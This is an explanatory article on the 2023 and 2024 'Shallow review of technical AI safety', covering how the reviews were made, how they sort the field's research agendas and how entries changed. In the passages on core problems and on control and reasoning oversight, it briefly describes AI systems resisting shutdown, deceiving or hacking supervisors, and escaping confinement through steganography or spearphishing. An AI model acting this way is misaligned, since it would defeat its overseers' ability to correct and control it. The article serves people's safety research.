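# The 2024 "Shallow review of technical AI safety"

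## The 2023 list of research agendas and why it was written

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* is an annotated list of the research programmes under way in technical AI safety, the branch of AI research that tries to stop very capable systems from having large effects nobody intended. Gavin Leech, who posts as technicalities, published it on LessWrong on 29 December 2024 with four co-authors: Stag, Stephen McAleese, jordine and Dr. David Mathers. They called it shallow because they spent only about an hour on each entry. It updates a list that Leech and Stag published on 27 November 2023, and a third edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, followed in December 2025. Leech is a forecaster and researcher who founded Arb Research. McAleese supplied many of the statistics about the field, according to *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, the project's page on Manifund,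 a site where donors fund individual proposals. In a later note there, Leech credited McAleese and the rest of the team with most of the work on past editions.

The list is divided into agendas, each a line of research with a shared aim or method. An agenda can span several companies, as mechanistic interpretability does (the attempt to reverse-engineer what a trained model computes), or it can be one person's work, like Steve Byrnes's study of how the brain produces social instincts. Some people appear under several agendas; in 2023, Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research appeared under three. The 2024 review acknowledges that this makes an agenda "an odd unit", and that listing work by agenda leaves out exploratory research, which has no manifesto setting out an agenda.

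Many researchers in this field publish first, and sometimes only, on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a forum for long essays on reasoning and AI, where readers vote and comment on posts. The Alignment Forum is for technical work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers want. Only approved members can post there directly, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. A reader who searches only journals and conference proceedings will therefore miss much of the work.

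The field is also young. When Leech entered it around 2018, people warned him that it was "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the philosophy of science for a discipline whose members have not yet agreed on their methods or central problems. Such a field has no standard textbook where newcomers can look up the options, and funders cannot easily see which ideas people are already working on. *5 homegrown EA projects seeking small donors* (2024) quotes a comment on the list's value to newcomers by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who later put money into the 2024 edition. He thought most of the value was in having every area worth considering in one place, with the key links. He saw less value in opinions about which areas matter more, unless the author has excellent taste.

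### Earlier surveys

A writer known as Larks reviewed the field every year from 2016 to 2021 for people deciding where to donate. Larks went through the field organisation by organisation, commented on the year's papers and compared each group's output with its budget. The series had stopped by 2023.

Thomas and Eli (2022) tried to explain the work itself in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, complaining that no good source already did so. They spent about 75 hours on it and produced a table of 24 groups, individuals and projects, with the problem, approach and size of each. They also gave their opinions of many of them. Thomas, for instance, saw less than a 10% chance that decision theory and similar mathematics would help to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth of ability. Other overviews they listed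 organised the field differently. Evan Hubinger had compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, and Andrew Critch had reviewed research areas and their relevance to existential risk.

In *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), Leech found the existing maps of the field "mostly too old to guide you". Comparing his review with the Thomas and Eli post supports this, even though the post was only a year old. In 2022 Redwood Research was working on interpretability and adversarial training. In 2023 Leech described it as testing whether safety measures hold up against a deliberately misaligned model, and he listed its interpretability work, with a question mark, among the ideas that seemed dead. Most of the staff of Ought, which was also in the 2022 table, had moved to a new organisation called Elicit.

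Leech also complained that the field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning almost nothing kept knowledge from being lost. People did not know what their colleagues were doing, which ideas others had abandoned, or which had continued under a new name.

### The November 2023 edition

The 2023 list exists in two copies, one on LessWrong and one on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The copies now differ because of later edits. Quotations here follow the LessWrong copy as it stood in May 2024, unless the EA Forum is mentioned. The LessWrong copy has the inclusion rule at the end, while the EA Forum copy has it near the top. The LessWrong copy also includes *Appendices to the live agendas* (2023), which Leech and Stag first posted separately for readability. A commenter told them that splitting an index makes it harder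 to use, and they agreed.

They intended the post as an index. Leech described it as a "link-dump" and as "unreadably long, so that it can be Ctrl-F-ed" (searched with the browser's find command). He imagined a reader who wonders what became of an idea heard at a conference, or who has just read a surprising result and wants to know who else is working on it. In the EA Forum copy, he advised most people to read the editorial and skim the section they work in. Unlike Larks, he was not mainly trying to direct donations.

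The list had a loose inclusion rule: "I've heard of it and >= 1 person was recently working on it". Leech had wanted to list only alignment work, but people pointed out that this would exclude most of what the field does, including evals (tests of what a trained model can do or tends to do), so he widened the scope to technical AGI safety. He left out governance and advocacy, which were booming in 2023, because he thought such work gets attention by its nature. He did not look for academics and ordinary company researchers who never describe their work as alignment, and he could not cover secret work.

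The rule for including a project began with "I've heard of it", so the list depended on one man's knowledge of the field. A commenter on LessWrong objected that picking projects familiar to the site's own community reinforced a bubble. The US National Science Foundation had just funded sixteen academic projects on safe learning systems, with grants of $250,000 to $800,000, and none of them was on the list. Leech replied that only Sharon Li, among those grantees, seemed to be doing anything relevant to AGI. The 2024 edition nevertheless included an entry for the programme.

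The opening summary of the post names four groups of agendas, and a fifth appears in the body:

1. **Understand existing models** covers evals, interpretability, and research into how models come to learn what they learn.
2. **Control the thing** covers ways of predictably affecting a model's behaviour: the standard methods of training on human feedback, the detection of deception, direct edits to a model's internals, and attempts to get it to learn human values and keep its goals in new situations.
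3. **Make AI solve it** holds the work that uses AI to help with the problem. Much of this is scalable oversight, methods by which AI helps people to supervise systems whose work they could not judge alone.
4. **Theory** runs from complete mathematical schemes for a safe AI to studies of what an agent is, how a very capable one could be kept open to correction, and how AI systems might cooperate.
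5. **Labs with miscellaneous efforts** takes in organisations such as Google DeepMind's alignment team and Apollo Research, which make many bets at once. Leech admitted that they were "awkward for a topic taxonomy".

Each piece of work was supposed to go in one place, with "see also" notes for overlaps, but this was hard to keep up. When someone on the EA Forum asked where to put a project that combines an explicit model of the world with a planning program that does not simply maximise, Leech suggested three possible places, each in a different group. The two copies of the post also differ on where they put OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was then tasked with preparing to align an automated AI researcher. The team is listed within scalable oversight on LessWrong and alongside it on the EA Forum.

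### What an entry contained

Most entries follow the same template. They begin with a one-sentence summary and a theory of change, which explains how the work is supposed to make AI safer. They then list some names, an estimate of full-time equivalent staff, outputs from 2023, published critiques, funders, and resources, usually a sum of money. Missing information is marked with a question mark or left blank. The entry on performative prediction, which studies AI systems whose forecasts can influence the outcome, lists one researcher, Rubi Hudson, and $33,200 from Manifund. Teams at large companies get the same template, and Leech suggested using the staff and money figures as a rough guide to the difference in size.

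These figures were rough. Leech and Stag worked from public documents and private correspondence and expected the post to contain more than ten false claims. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy wrote that her agenda had about two full-time people, not three to six. Information about funding was evidently so poorly shared that Victor Levoso first learned of his own grant from the post. It listed him with a grant from Lightspeed, a funder that had told him it was turning him down. Stag had apparently found the grant on a page of funding recommendations. A week or so later, Lightspeed wrote to Levoso that he would be getting money after all, though it had not yet arrived.

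One line of the template was never filled in. It read "Trustworthy command, closure, opsec, common good, alignment mindset", with a question mark after it, and it stood on nearly every entry. The terms come from Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, had drafted that document in November 2017, after an AI researcher asked him what a good AGI project would need. He thought that no existing project qualified. Yudkowsky defined the five terms as follows:

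- **Trustworthy command:** the people with legal and practical control of the project, including any running AGI, can be trusted with it.
- **Closure:** the organisation is able to keep its findings within a trusted circle, where the default would be to release them.
- **Opsec** (operational security): outsiders, foreign intelligence agencies among them, cannot get hold of the code.
- **Common good:** the leaders and staff have a credible commitment to the welfare of people now and to the long-term future.
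- **Alignment mindset:** somebody with real technical authority can invent deep new safety measures, and everybody on the project expects alignment to be extremely difficult and dangerous.

His sixth dimension was having enough resources to stay a year or more ahead of less cautious rivals. Resources have their own line in the 2023 list.

Leech called the unscored line "Chekhov's evaluation", after the playwright's rule that a gun on the stage must go off. He wrote that he did not mean to disparage anyone, only to remind readers that "we often know little about each other". The reminder works best for the large laboratories, because Yudkowsky had in mind organisations that would build AGI and have code worth stealing. It is hard to say what operational security would mean for one theorist with a small grant, so some of the question marks mean that the answer is unknown and others that the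 question scarcely applies. Leech and his co-authors dropped the line in 2024, saying that they had made their point and that the line was clutter.

### The editorial

Leech put most of his opinions in a page of short remarks before the entries. He wrote that the big laboratories seemed to be "betting the farm on scalable oversight". OpenAI had promised a fifth of its secured computing power to Superalignment, and DeepMind and Anthropic had oversight agendas of their own. Leech thought this approach would succeed only if there was no huge jump in capabilities and no model learned the wrong lesson in a way that couldn't be undone. Scalable oversight relies on each generation of AI to help supervise the next, so a sudden jump could leave the older models too far behind to help.

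Leech also suspected that mechanistic interpretability "probably has its share of people by now". He marked this as low confidence and granted that the subject is an excellent way into the field, with plenty of ready-made projects for beginners. A footnote to the same post quotes an opposing view from a writer called Niplav, who compares interpretability to GiveDirectly, the charity that gives cash to poor people and serves as the benchmark other charities must beat. In Niplav's view, the work is tractable, helps in many possible situations and can absorb almost unlimited effort with only slowly falling returns. The two views differ on how fast those returns fall, and Leech offered no evidence on that.

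Leech's broadest judgement was that the field had a plan nobody had chosen, in which researchers would "throw together a dozen things which work in sub-AGIs and hope". He listed training on human feedback, direct changes to a model's internal activity, confinement, careful selection of training data, oversight that may not scale and some automated alignment research. A culture of safety would also slow things down a little. The hope in any such plan is that one layer catches what another misses. Leech ended the remark with "Who knows" and did not say whether he expected the plan to succeed.

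He also used the editorial to praise MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, and to welcome the philosophers and other newcomers. He worried that the word "alignment" would attract opportunists now that it was well known enough for Barack Obama to touch on the subject. He regretted that excluding governance from the list had also left out technical work for policy, such as safety cases (structured arguments that a particular system is safe to use) and the monitoring of computing power.

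Leech's remark that "the live agendas have changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field best explains why he wrote the list. In a footnote, he made an exception for labels as vague as "ontology identification", the study of how an AI system represents the world. The turnover was real but smaller than "completely" implies, because several ideas in his Graveyard, the list of ideas that seemed to be dead, had only changed their names. Debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, had become "Critiques" and "ERO", and impact measures had become "power aversion". Someone who had been away for five years would have had trouble telling which agendas were dead and which had been renamed. One LessWrong reader was surprised to find no mention of iterated amplification, a well-known proposal for building a strong overseer out of weaker ones. It was there under its initials,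 IDA, and Leech explained that people no longer used the name much.

Leech closed the introduction with "See you in 5 years", but the next edition came out thirteen months later. He had written the first without funding, and said in the comments that he would consider a second if someone funded it. Nanda then paid the $8,000 minimum Leech had asked for on Manifund, and Open Philanthropy recommended a further $5,000 for the update (*Arb Research shallow review of AI safety research*).

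## How the 2024 review was made and how it sorts the field

Leech and his co-authors based the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* on the 2023 list. They looked for work published on each agenda during 2024, and moved agendas for which they found none to a short separate list. They put agendas and groups they knew to be inactive in the Graveyard. An agenda could therefore leave the main list while people were still working on it, if they published nothing that year.

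The team searched more widely for new entries than in 2023, when the list had depended on what Leech had heard of. They used a program to collect papers from machine-learning conferences and from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal. They also collected every post on the Alignment Forum and went through the top 100, judged by readers' votes and novelty. They included work that seemed relevant to them: "The inclusion criterion is vibes". They didn't name the conferences or the search terms, so nobody else could repeat the search to see what it had missed.

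The 2024 "Shallow review of technical AI safety" is based on about an hour's work per entry, followed by comments from outside reviewers on the draft. Its acknowledgments list fourteen reviewers, several of whom work on agendas in the list, such as Vanessa Kosoy and Gabriel Alfour of the company Conjecture. Reviewers like these can catch mistakes that an outsider would miss in an hour, but they also have a stake in how their work is described. Some of their disagreements appear in footnotes. For example, Nora Ammann objected to the description of guaranteed safe AI, which aims to build systems that come with proofs of safety. The draft said people would state their preferences about the future, but she would rather have them specify which states of the world are unsafe.

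The team used only public information and expected systematic errors as a result, because every organisation also has private information. They had trouble finding academic work, partly because some of AI safety had become mainstream and its newer researchers do not post on the forums. They again left out technical governance, policy and activism, and said this was a bigger omission than the year before. By then, the careers charity 80,000 Hours had made governance researcher its top recommendation, a place technical safety had held for four years.

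### The six branches

The list has six main branches, which divide into smaller branches and then into agendas. The main branches, except safety by design and miscellaneous, keep their names and broad purposes from 2023.

**Understand existing models** opens with evals, and that entry includes RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that the nonprofit METR used to compare AI agents with human experts. Another entry covers sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, each meant to match one concept. The outputs listed there include *Gemma Scope*, a collection of these tools for Google's open models. The research group Timaeus looks for the moments in training when new structures form inside a model, and its work appears under *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*.

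**Control the thing** covers work on reliably detecting and stopping misbehaviour. The largest agenda here is ordinary post-training, which adjusts a model by rating or correcting its outputs. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* is one example. Many people call this agenda "prosaic alignment", but the team renamed it "iterative alignment" because a label should be one that the people it describes would accept. A second agenda is control evaluations, in which Redwood Research secretly swaps in a deliberately misaligned model to see whether the safeguards expose it before a simulated catastrophe. *AI Control* is one paper from this work. The branch also includes guaranteed safe AI, whose outputs include the programme thesis of Safeguarded AI, a project funded by the British government.

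**Safety by design** covers research on whether people could build useful AI without deep learning, the training of large neural networks whose workings nobody fully understands. Its only entry is Conjecture's cognitive software. Conjecture, which published *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, wants to write programs that reason in steps people can follow. The category also has a cross-reference to the parts of guaranteed safe AI that use explicit models of the world.

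**Make AI solve it** is still mostly scalable oversight. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker model supervises a stronger one, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tests versions of this. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Transluce, a nonprofit that makes open tools for examining AI, trained "investigator agents" to search another model for behaviours a user specifies.

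**Theory** covers work on questions the field needs to answer before it can solve anything. The natural abstractions agenda is research into whether different minds arrive at similar concepts because of how the world is. Its outputs include *Natural Latents: The Concepts*. Work on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, produced *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*. The Causal Incentives group published *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

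**Miscellaneous** covers work that is hard to classify, including the organisations with mixed efforts that had their own group in 2023. It includes the Center for AI Safety, listed with WMDP, a test of whether models have knowledge useful for making weapons. It also includes the UK AI Safety Institute, which released Inspect, a software framework for running evals.

### Problems, cases and approaches

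The 2024 entries keep most of the 2023 template and add three labels. These are the team's best guesses about which problems an agenda would help with if it succeeded, how hard alignment is under the agenda's assumptions, and what kind of work it mainly involves.

The review's list of problems comes from *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) by David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad. The wording below follows the review's shortened version.

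1. **Value is fragile and hard to specify.** Nobody can write down everything people care about, and a small error could be disastrous.
2. **Corrigibility is anti-natural.** An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown or modification.
3. **Pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities.** A pivotal process is a course of action big enough to prevent an AI catastrophe, and an AI able to carry it out would itself be dangerous.
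4. **Goals misgeneralize out of distribution.** A model that pursues the right goal in training may pursue a different one in unfamiliar situations.
5. **Instrumental convergence.** Agents with very different final goals will want the same means, such as resources and their own survival.
6. **Pivotal processes likely require incomprehensibly complex plans.** People may not be able to check a plan that is big enough to work.
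7. **Superintelligence can fool human supervisors.** People who judge its work may approve of things they would reject if they understood them.
8. **Superintelligence can hack software supervisors.** It could find and exploit flaws in the programs that monitor or score it.
9. **Humans cannot be first-class parties to a superintelligent value handshake.** Superintelligent systems might agree to merge their goals, and people could not bargain with them as equals.
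10. **Humanlike minds/goals are not necessarily safe.** Dalrymple's only reference for this one is Joseph Stalin.
11. **Someone else will deploy unsafe superintelligence first.** They may even have stolen it from a more careful developer.
12. **A boxed AGI might exfiltrate itself.** A confined system could escape by hiding messages in its output (steganography) or by tricking a chosen person (spearphishing).
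13. **Fair, sane pivotal processes.** Anyone proposing drastic action should come as close as possible to making every citizen better off, including by that citizen's own lights.

Problem 6 never appears in the entries, and the team warned that they used problems 3, 11 and 13 sparsely and unreliably, because all four lie largely outside the review's scope. Problems 1 and 7 each appear in about twenty entries, and problem 2 appears in only four.

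Dalrymple paired each problem on his list with the way his own proposal, Safeguarded AI, would solve it if it proved feasible, so the list was not written as a neutral checklist for the field. The review puts five numbered problems beside guaranteed safe AI, the agenda that includes his proposal, and no entry has more. That may be a fair estimate of the agenda's ambition, but an agenda is bound to score well on a list that one of its leading advocates drew up around it. Shallow Review's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the website of the next edition, calls the problems "noncanonical" and ties them to one particular view of the field.

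The other two labels come from Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI, who wanted a better way to tell alignment research from research that makes AI more capable. In *Defining alignment research* (2024), he argued that sorting research by its effects does not work. Training on human feedback, for example, makes a model both more obedient and better at its tasks. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. He proposed sorting research by two traits and gave an example for each combination.

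| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling (making models bigger) | Training on human feedback | Adversarial robustness |
| **Behaviourist science** | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| **Cognitivist science** | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Engineers try to make things work, behaviourists study which inputs lead to which outputs, and cognitivists study what happens inside the model. Ngo took the last two terms from the history of psychology, where researchers who studied only behaviour eventually had to accept the study of thought. He defined alignment research as work near the bottom right of the grid and capabilities research as work near the top left, though he granted that the exact placements were subjective.

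Leech and his co-authors added a fourth approach, maths and philosophy, which supplies concepts for the other three. They also renamed Ngo's average case the "optimistic" case. In an optimistic world, a model's written reasoning accurately reflects how it reaches its answers, training on human text gives it roughly human values, and dangerous abilities are harder to achieve than alignment. In the worst case, models commonly seek power, deceive people without practice, and manipulate their own training. The pessimistic case lies between these.

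The new name also changed the meaning of the scale. Ngo contrasted research that improves a model's average performance with research that prevents its rare worst behaviour. The review's scale measures how difficult alignment is in the situations an agenda is meant for. An agenda's target case in the review is therefore a poor guide to where Ngo would have put it. For example, training on human feedback is in the pessimistic column of Ngo's grid but falls under the optimistic case in the review.

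### One entry in full: ARC Theory

The entry for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works mainly on theory, shows how the fields fit together. ARC sums up its agenda as mechanistic interpretability plus formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as intended. Its theory of change is to find a scalable way to predict when any model will misbehave.

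ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) explains why proofs about neural networks are not enough. A proof has to allow for every way in which a network's parts might interact, including interactions that hardly matter, and this makes the guarantee too weak to be useful. ARC therefore wants "heuristic explanations", which assume no hidden structure until someone points it out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of pi are zeros, but anyone who treats the digits as random will guess a tenth. Unlike a proof, that guess can be revised if someone finds a pattern.

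ARC also proposed a way to measure how good an explanation is. It adds the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains once you have it, both in bits. One example is a small logic circuit with eight inputs, and so 256 possible settings, that always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, the surprise is 256 bits, one for each setting. Noticing that the last gate is an OR gate adds one bit of explanation, but such a gate gives TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the total falls to about 107 bits. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other explains the output completely, bringing the total down to 23 bits.

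The entry is labelled with problems 4 and 8. Problem 4 fits well, because *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (Hilton, 2024) describes one of ARC's two central aims as keeping a model on its operators' side when it meets unfamiliar inputs. The other aim is to get a model to report what it believes, even when someone has tampered with the evidence and fooled the people checking it. That sounds at least as much like problem 7 as problem 8, and the team did not explain their choice. The worst-case label is easier to justify, because ARC assumes the worst where a method's success depends on unknown facts about future AI. The team listed the broad approach as both "cognitive" and "maths/philosophy".

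The entry lists six researchers and an estimated staff of 1–10 full-time equivalents. The funders were the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with $1.7m in publicly announced funding for 2023–4. The entry also lists two related lines of work, drawing out what a model knows and spotting when it reaches an answer by an unusual route.

One of the five outputs in the entry put the idea to an experimental test. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often small language models would produce particular words or word fragments on random inputs. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost never find a case. They compared two kinds of method:

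- **Importance sampling** concentrates on inputs likely to produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for having favoured them.
- **Activation extrapolation** fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity or output scores, and uses it to estimate events too rare to appear in the sample. One version, inspired by ARC's theory, splits each sample of internal activity into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them. This turns 65,536 samples into more than four billion artificial ones.

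Importance sampling and the extrapolation method inspired by ARC's theory both beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because a search for bad inputs fails when those inputs are too hard to find. ARC has since made competing with sampling an explicit test of its approach. Its goal is now a method that is certifiably at least as accurate as sampling, according to the *Heuristic explanations* entry in the 2025 Shallow Review.

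The entry's main critique is by Dmitry Vaintrob, one of the fourteen people who commented on the review's draft. Replying to Hilton's overview, Vaintrob agreed that heuristic explanations were worth studying but saw little evidence that they could support everything ARC wanted to build on them. He compared ARC's plan to Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from cellular automata, which are simple grids of cells that change by fixed rules. Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read and admitted that his answer did not fully rebut it. But he argued that interpretability without such mathematics had also achieved little on practical tasks, so the field should back several approaches.

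The entry has no field for how likely an agenda is to succeed. For ARC, Christiano (2026) has since estimated about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He gave the estimate in *Returning to ARC*, where he announced his return as executive director. He still thought the work worth trying, because success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

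### Where the scheme strains

The labels fit ARC fairly well because ARC works on the kind of problem Dalrymple had in mind, but they fit some of the largest areas of the field badly. For evals, the team answered the question about problems with "none; a barometer for risk". A test can show that a model can deceive its supervisors without preventing it from doing so. Developers and regulators still need that information, so the answer "none" is little indication of how useful the work is.

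Ordinary post-training fits Dalrymple's numbered problems even less well. In place of a problem number, the review remarks that "this agenda implicitly questions this framing". The team had to infer the agenda's theory of change, which they marked "imputed". According to the review, people who rely on post-training assume that models improve smoothly, find deception hard and do not form hidden goals of their own. If those assumptions hold, many of Dalrymple's problems never become serious. Using the problem labels to score agendas therefore assumes a position on how hard alignment is.

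Some smaller entries are puzzling. The entry for Simplex, a group that studies what a system must track to predict the future, lists only problem 9, about bargaining with superintelligence. The entry for the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe's laboratory lists a problem that is not on Dalrymple's list.

The tree has no branch called "alignment", partly because much interpretability research is also meant to help align or control models. The word is also ambiguous. The editorial cites a proposal by Grietzer and Jha to retire it because it covers six different aims, from preventing an AI takeover to securing good long-run outcomes for society. Apollo Research works on evals, interpretability and control, so listing it under any one of them would hide much of its work. It ended up under "miscellaneous", along with Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's alignment teams. That branch has eighteen of the list's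 sixty-odd headings, and the team conceded that it held "quite a lot of the juiciest work". They took this as a sign that their taxonomy was wrong or that a tree didn't suit the field. Leech later wrote on Manifund that an AI-made version of the taxonomy had been "extremely lacklustre", and he expected people to have to redo much of the sorting by hand.

One commenter made a more basic objection, that the review should not exist because its length fools people into thinking the field has made a lot of progress. The team still thought the review was worth doing, but warned at the top of the editorial that it was "an exercise in quantity" and that "activity is not the same as progress". Readers have to judge for themselves whether any of the work helps, and the review gives them only limited means to do so. The team declined to comment on quality and pointed instead to one researcher's personal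 choice of the year's best work. Each entry has a line for published critiques, but the team had found none for about twenty of them.

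## What changed between 2023 and 2024 in agendas, staff and money

Before work on the 2024 edition began, Neel Nanda wrote on Manifund that he was "not super convinced that a ton has changed since 2023", though he thought an update was worth paying for. The two lists largely support his view. Most of the 2023 agendas are still on the 2024 list, and many of the differences come from how the team named and categorized the work.

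| Agenda or group | In the 2024 list | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prosaic alignment | Iterative alignment | The name |
| Ambitious mechanistic interpretability | Good-enough mechanistic interpretability | The stated goal |
| Open Agency Architecture; provably safe systems | Guaranteed safe AI, moved from Theory to "Control the thing" | The filing, and the number of people |
| Conjecture's cognitive emulation | Cognitive software, in the new branch "Safety by design" | Mostly the filing |
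| Sparse autoencoders | New entry | An existing method grew quickly |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | New entry | The research |
| Transluce | New entry | A new organisation |
| UK and US safety institutes | New entries | New institutions, and a wider list |
| Concept extrapolation; performative prediction | No active entry | Unclear |
| MIRI's agent foundations | Graveyard | The research stopped at MIRI |
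| OpenAI's Superalignment team | Name in the Graveyard, agenda still active | The people and the team |

### Renamed, merged and moved

The research under "iterative alignment" is the same as in 2023, and so is the estimate of roughly a thousand people, but the team made the entry less generous. The 2023 version included Leech's best case for the approach, that developers can notice and correct for some of the ways in which training pushes a model too hard towards a flawed target. In 2024 the team replaced that argument with the assumptions Leech had attributed to people who rely on post-training, and presented them as the theory of change.

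The new name for mechanistic interpretability reflects a more modest goal. In 2023 Gavin Leech described the work as completely reconstructing, circuit by circuit, the algorithms a model has learned. Developers could then delete or edit any model whose circuits showed that it would do bad things. According to the 2024 entry, most of this research aims only for an account principled enough to reveal deception, not a full reconstruction. Chris Olah and Nanda appear in both versions, and the team didn't say whether researchers had become less ambitious or the 2023 entry had overstated their aims.

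Some changes are purely clerical. Activation engineering, which steers a model by altering its internal activity as it runs, had entries under both interpretability and control in 2023 but has only one entry in 2024. The team also moved the theory of change for causal abstractions, an approach to interpretability, to natural abstractions, an agenda in a different branch. A reader who compared only the natural abstractions entries would wrongly think that its researchers had adopted a new plan.

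Some agendas kept much the same name while their work changed. In 2023, mechanistic anomaly detection was a Redwood Research project about AI systems that tamper with the measurements people use to judge them. The 2024 review listed Nora Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, and Erik Jenner, and the aim was to learn what a model's normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. Shard theory, which treats an agent's values as a collection of separate influences, became "(Descendents of) shard theory", which the team described as now more of an experimental machine-learning agenda.

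In 2023, Conjecture's entry was called cognitive emulation and was listed under Theory. The plan was to build AI that reasons in partly human ways, which would help against more dangerous systems and make it politically easier to ban them. The 2024 entry is the only full one in a new branch, "Safety by design". It leaves out the ban and describes tools for writing and running "cognitive programs", including a programming language called Tactics. Conjecture was still working on cognitive emulation, so most of the apparent novelty comes from the new branch.

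### Guaranteed safe AI

The largest merger joined two proposals that Leech had filed in 2023 under "galaxy-brained end-to-end" solutions, a part of Theory. In David Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, AI would help build a simulation of the world that people can understand, and then plan inside it. In Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark's provably safe systems, an AI would have to prove that each action it recommends stays within fixed limits. Leech had already written that he hoped the two would merge.

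The 2024 entry covers several teams with large differences between them. Put together from that entry, the general scheme works like this:

1. People build a formal model of the part of the world in which the AI will act, with help from AI.
2. They state, in the terms of that model, which outcomes they want or which ones the AI must avoid.
3. The AI recommends an action and supplies a proof that the action meets those conditions.
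4. A separate program checks the proof and lets the action through only if the proof holds.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to trust the AI that makes the recommendation. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so a simple program can check proofs from a system too capable for people to judge directly. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* notes that this also avoids the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows.

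The hard part is modeling the world. A proof only shows that an action is safe in the model, so the action could still do harm through something the model leaves out. People also have to express ideas such as injury or consent in the model's terms, and the review acknowledges that the approach needs a solution to this problem. "Guaranteed" is a strong word for some versions because, according to a footnote, the checking is often looser than formal verification and may only show that an action is probably safe.

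Here the research changed as well as its category. In 2023 Leech estimated that about five full-time people worked on the Open Agency Architecture and perhaps one on provably safe systems. The 2024 estimate for the agenda that merged them is 10–50, and its list of names now includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The team chose to move the agenda to "Control the thing". This makes some sense because the scheme puts a gate between the AI and the world, but most of the other work in that branch deals with the neural networks people already use. The move also makes Theory look smaller than it would have under the 2023 arrangement. Of Theory's five end-to-end proposals in 2023, only two remained after Conjecture and the two merged agendas left.

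### New entries

The 2024 review gives sparse autoencoders their own entry. The 2023 entry for mechanistic interpretability already listed work on "monosemantic features", the single-concept features these tools are meant to find. The separate entry reflects how much people had since published on them, and its 2024 outputs include work from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Critiques had grown too, and one listed in the 2024 entry is that the features an autoencoder finds depend heavily on its training data.

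The 2024 review added an entry for weak-to-strong generalisation, a new line of research. The entry lists Jan Leike and Collin Burns, who were both under Superalignment in 2023, along with researchers from Google DeepMind. Its theory of change is to find methods that supervise stronger models better than human feedback does, then watch for when those methods fail as models improve. Transluce was a new organisation with a staff of six, led by Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann. Its funders included John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, both co-founders of OpenAI.

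The UK's AI safety institute is older than the first list, having begun as the Frontier Model Taskforce in April 2023, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*. Leech knew about such work in 2023, because his estimate of evals funding that year excluded "the new government efforts". The institute grew quickly and had more than 30 technical researchers by the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, according to the *Fourth progress report* (2024) of the AI Security Institute (its name since February 2025). The US institute's work in the 2024 list includes testing Anthropic and OpenAI models before their release, jointly with the UK institute.

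Other additions to the list were existing research. Andrew Saxe's laboratory, for example, studies how neural networks learn, mainly for what this might reveal about biology, and the team's theory of change is that others will use the results for safety. A wider search was bound to find research like this, although Leech wrote on Manifund that searching conferences had found less academic work than he had hoped.

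### Entries that disappeared

Concept extrapolation and performative prediction have no active entry in 2024. Concept extrapolation was Stuart Armstrong's attempt to make an AI safely apply what it learned in training to new situations, and ask for guidance when it is unclear how to do so. Leech had estimated, with a question mark, that four people worked on it. An agenda could come off the main list after a year without public work, so neither absence is strong evidence that anyone had given up.

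The same is true of several other small projects. Victor Levoso's study of whether a Google model really learns from trial and error within a single session had an $86,000 grant in 2023 but has no active entry in 2024. A two-person project to define disempowerment mathematically has no active entry either. A project this small can disappear from the review because one person takes a job or spends more than a year on a paper. The ending is clearer for a small group that studied the "sharp left turn", a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outrun its alignment, because the group had already published a post-mortem in 2023.

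In 2023 Anthropic had an agenda called externalised reasoning oversight, which trained models to write out their actual reasoning and penalised any that looked dangerous. The 2024 review moved it to the list of agendas without public outputs. Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project, who have a new entry in 2024, also hope to catch bad intentions in a model's written reasoning, but they reject the penalties because these give a model a reason to hide what it is thinking. Kokotajlo proposes that one model do the reasoning and another write the reply, so that nobody has to train the reasoning to look good. A paraphraser would also reword the reasoning to break up any hidden messages.

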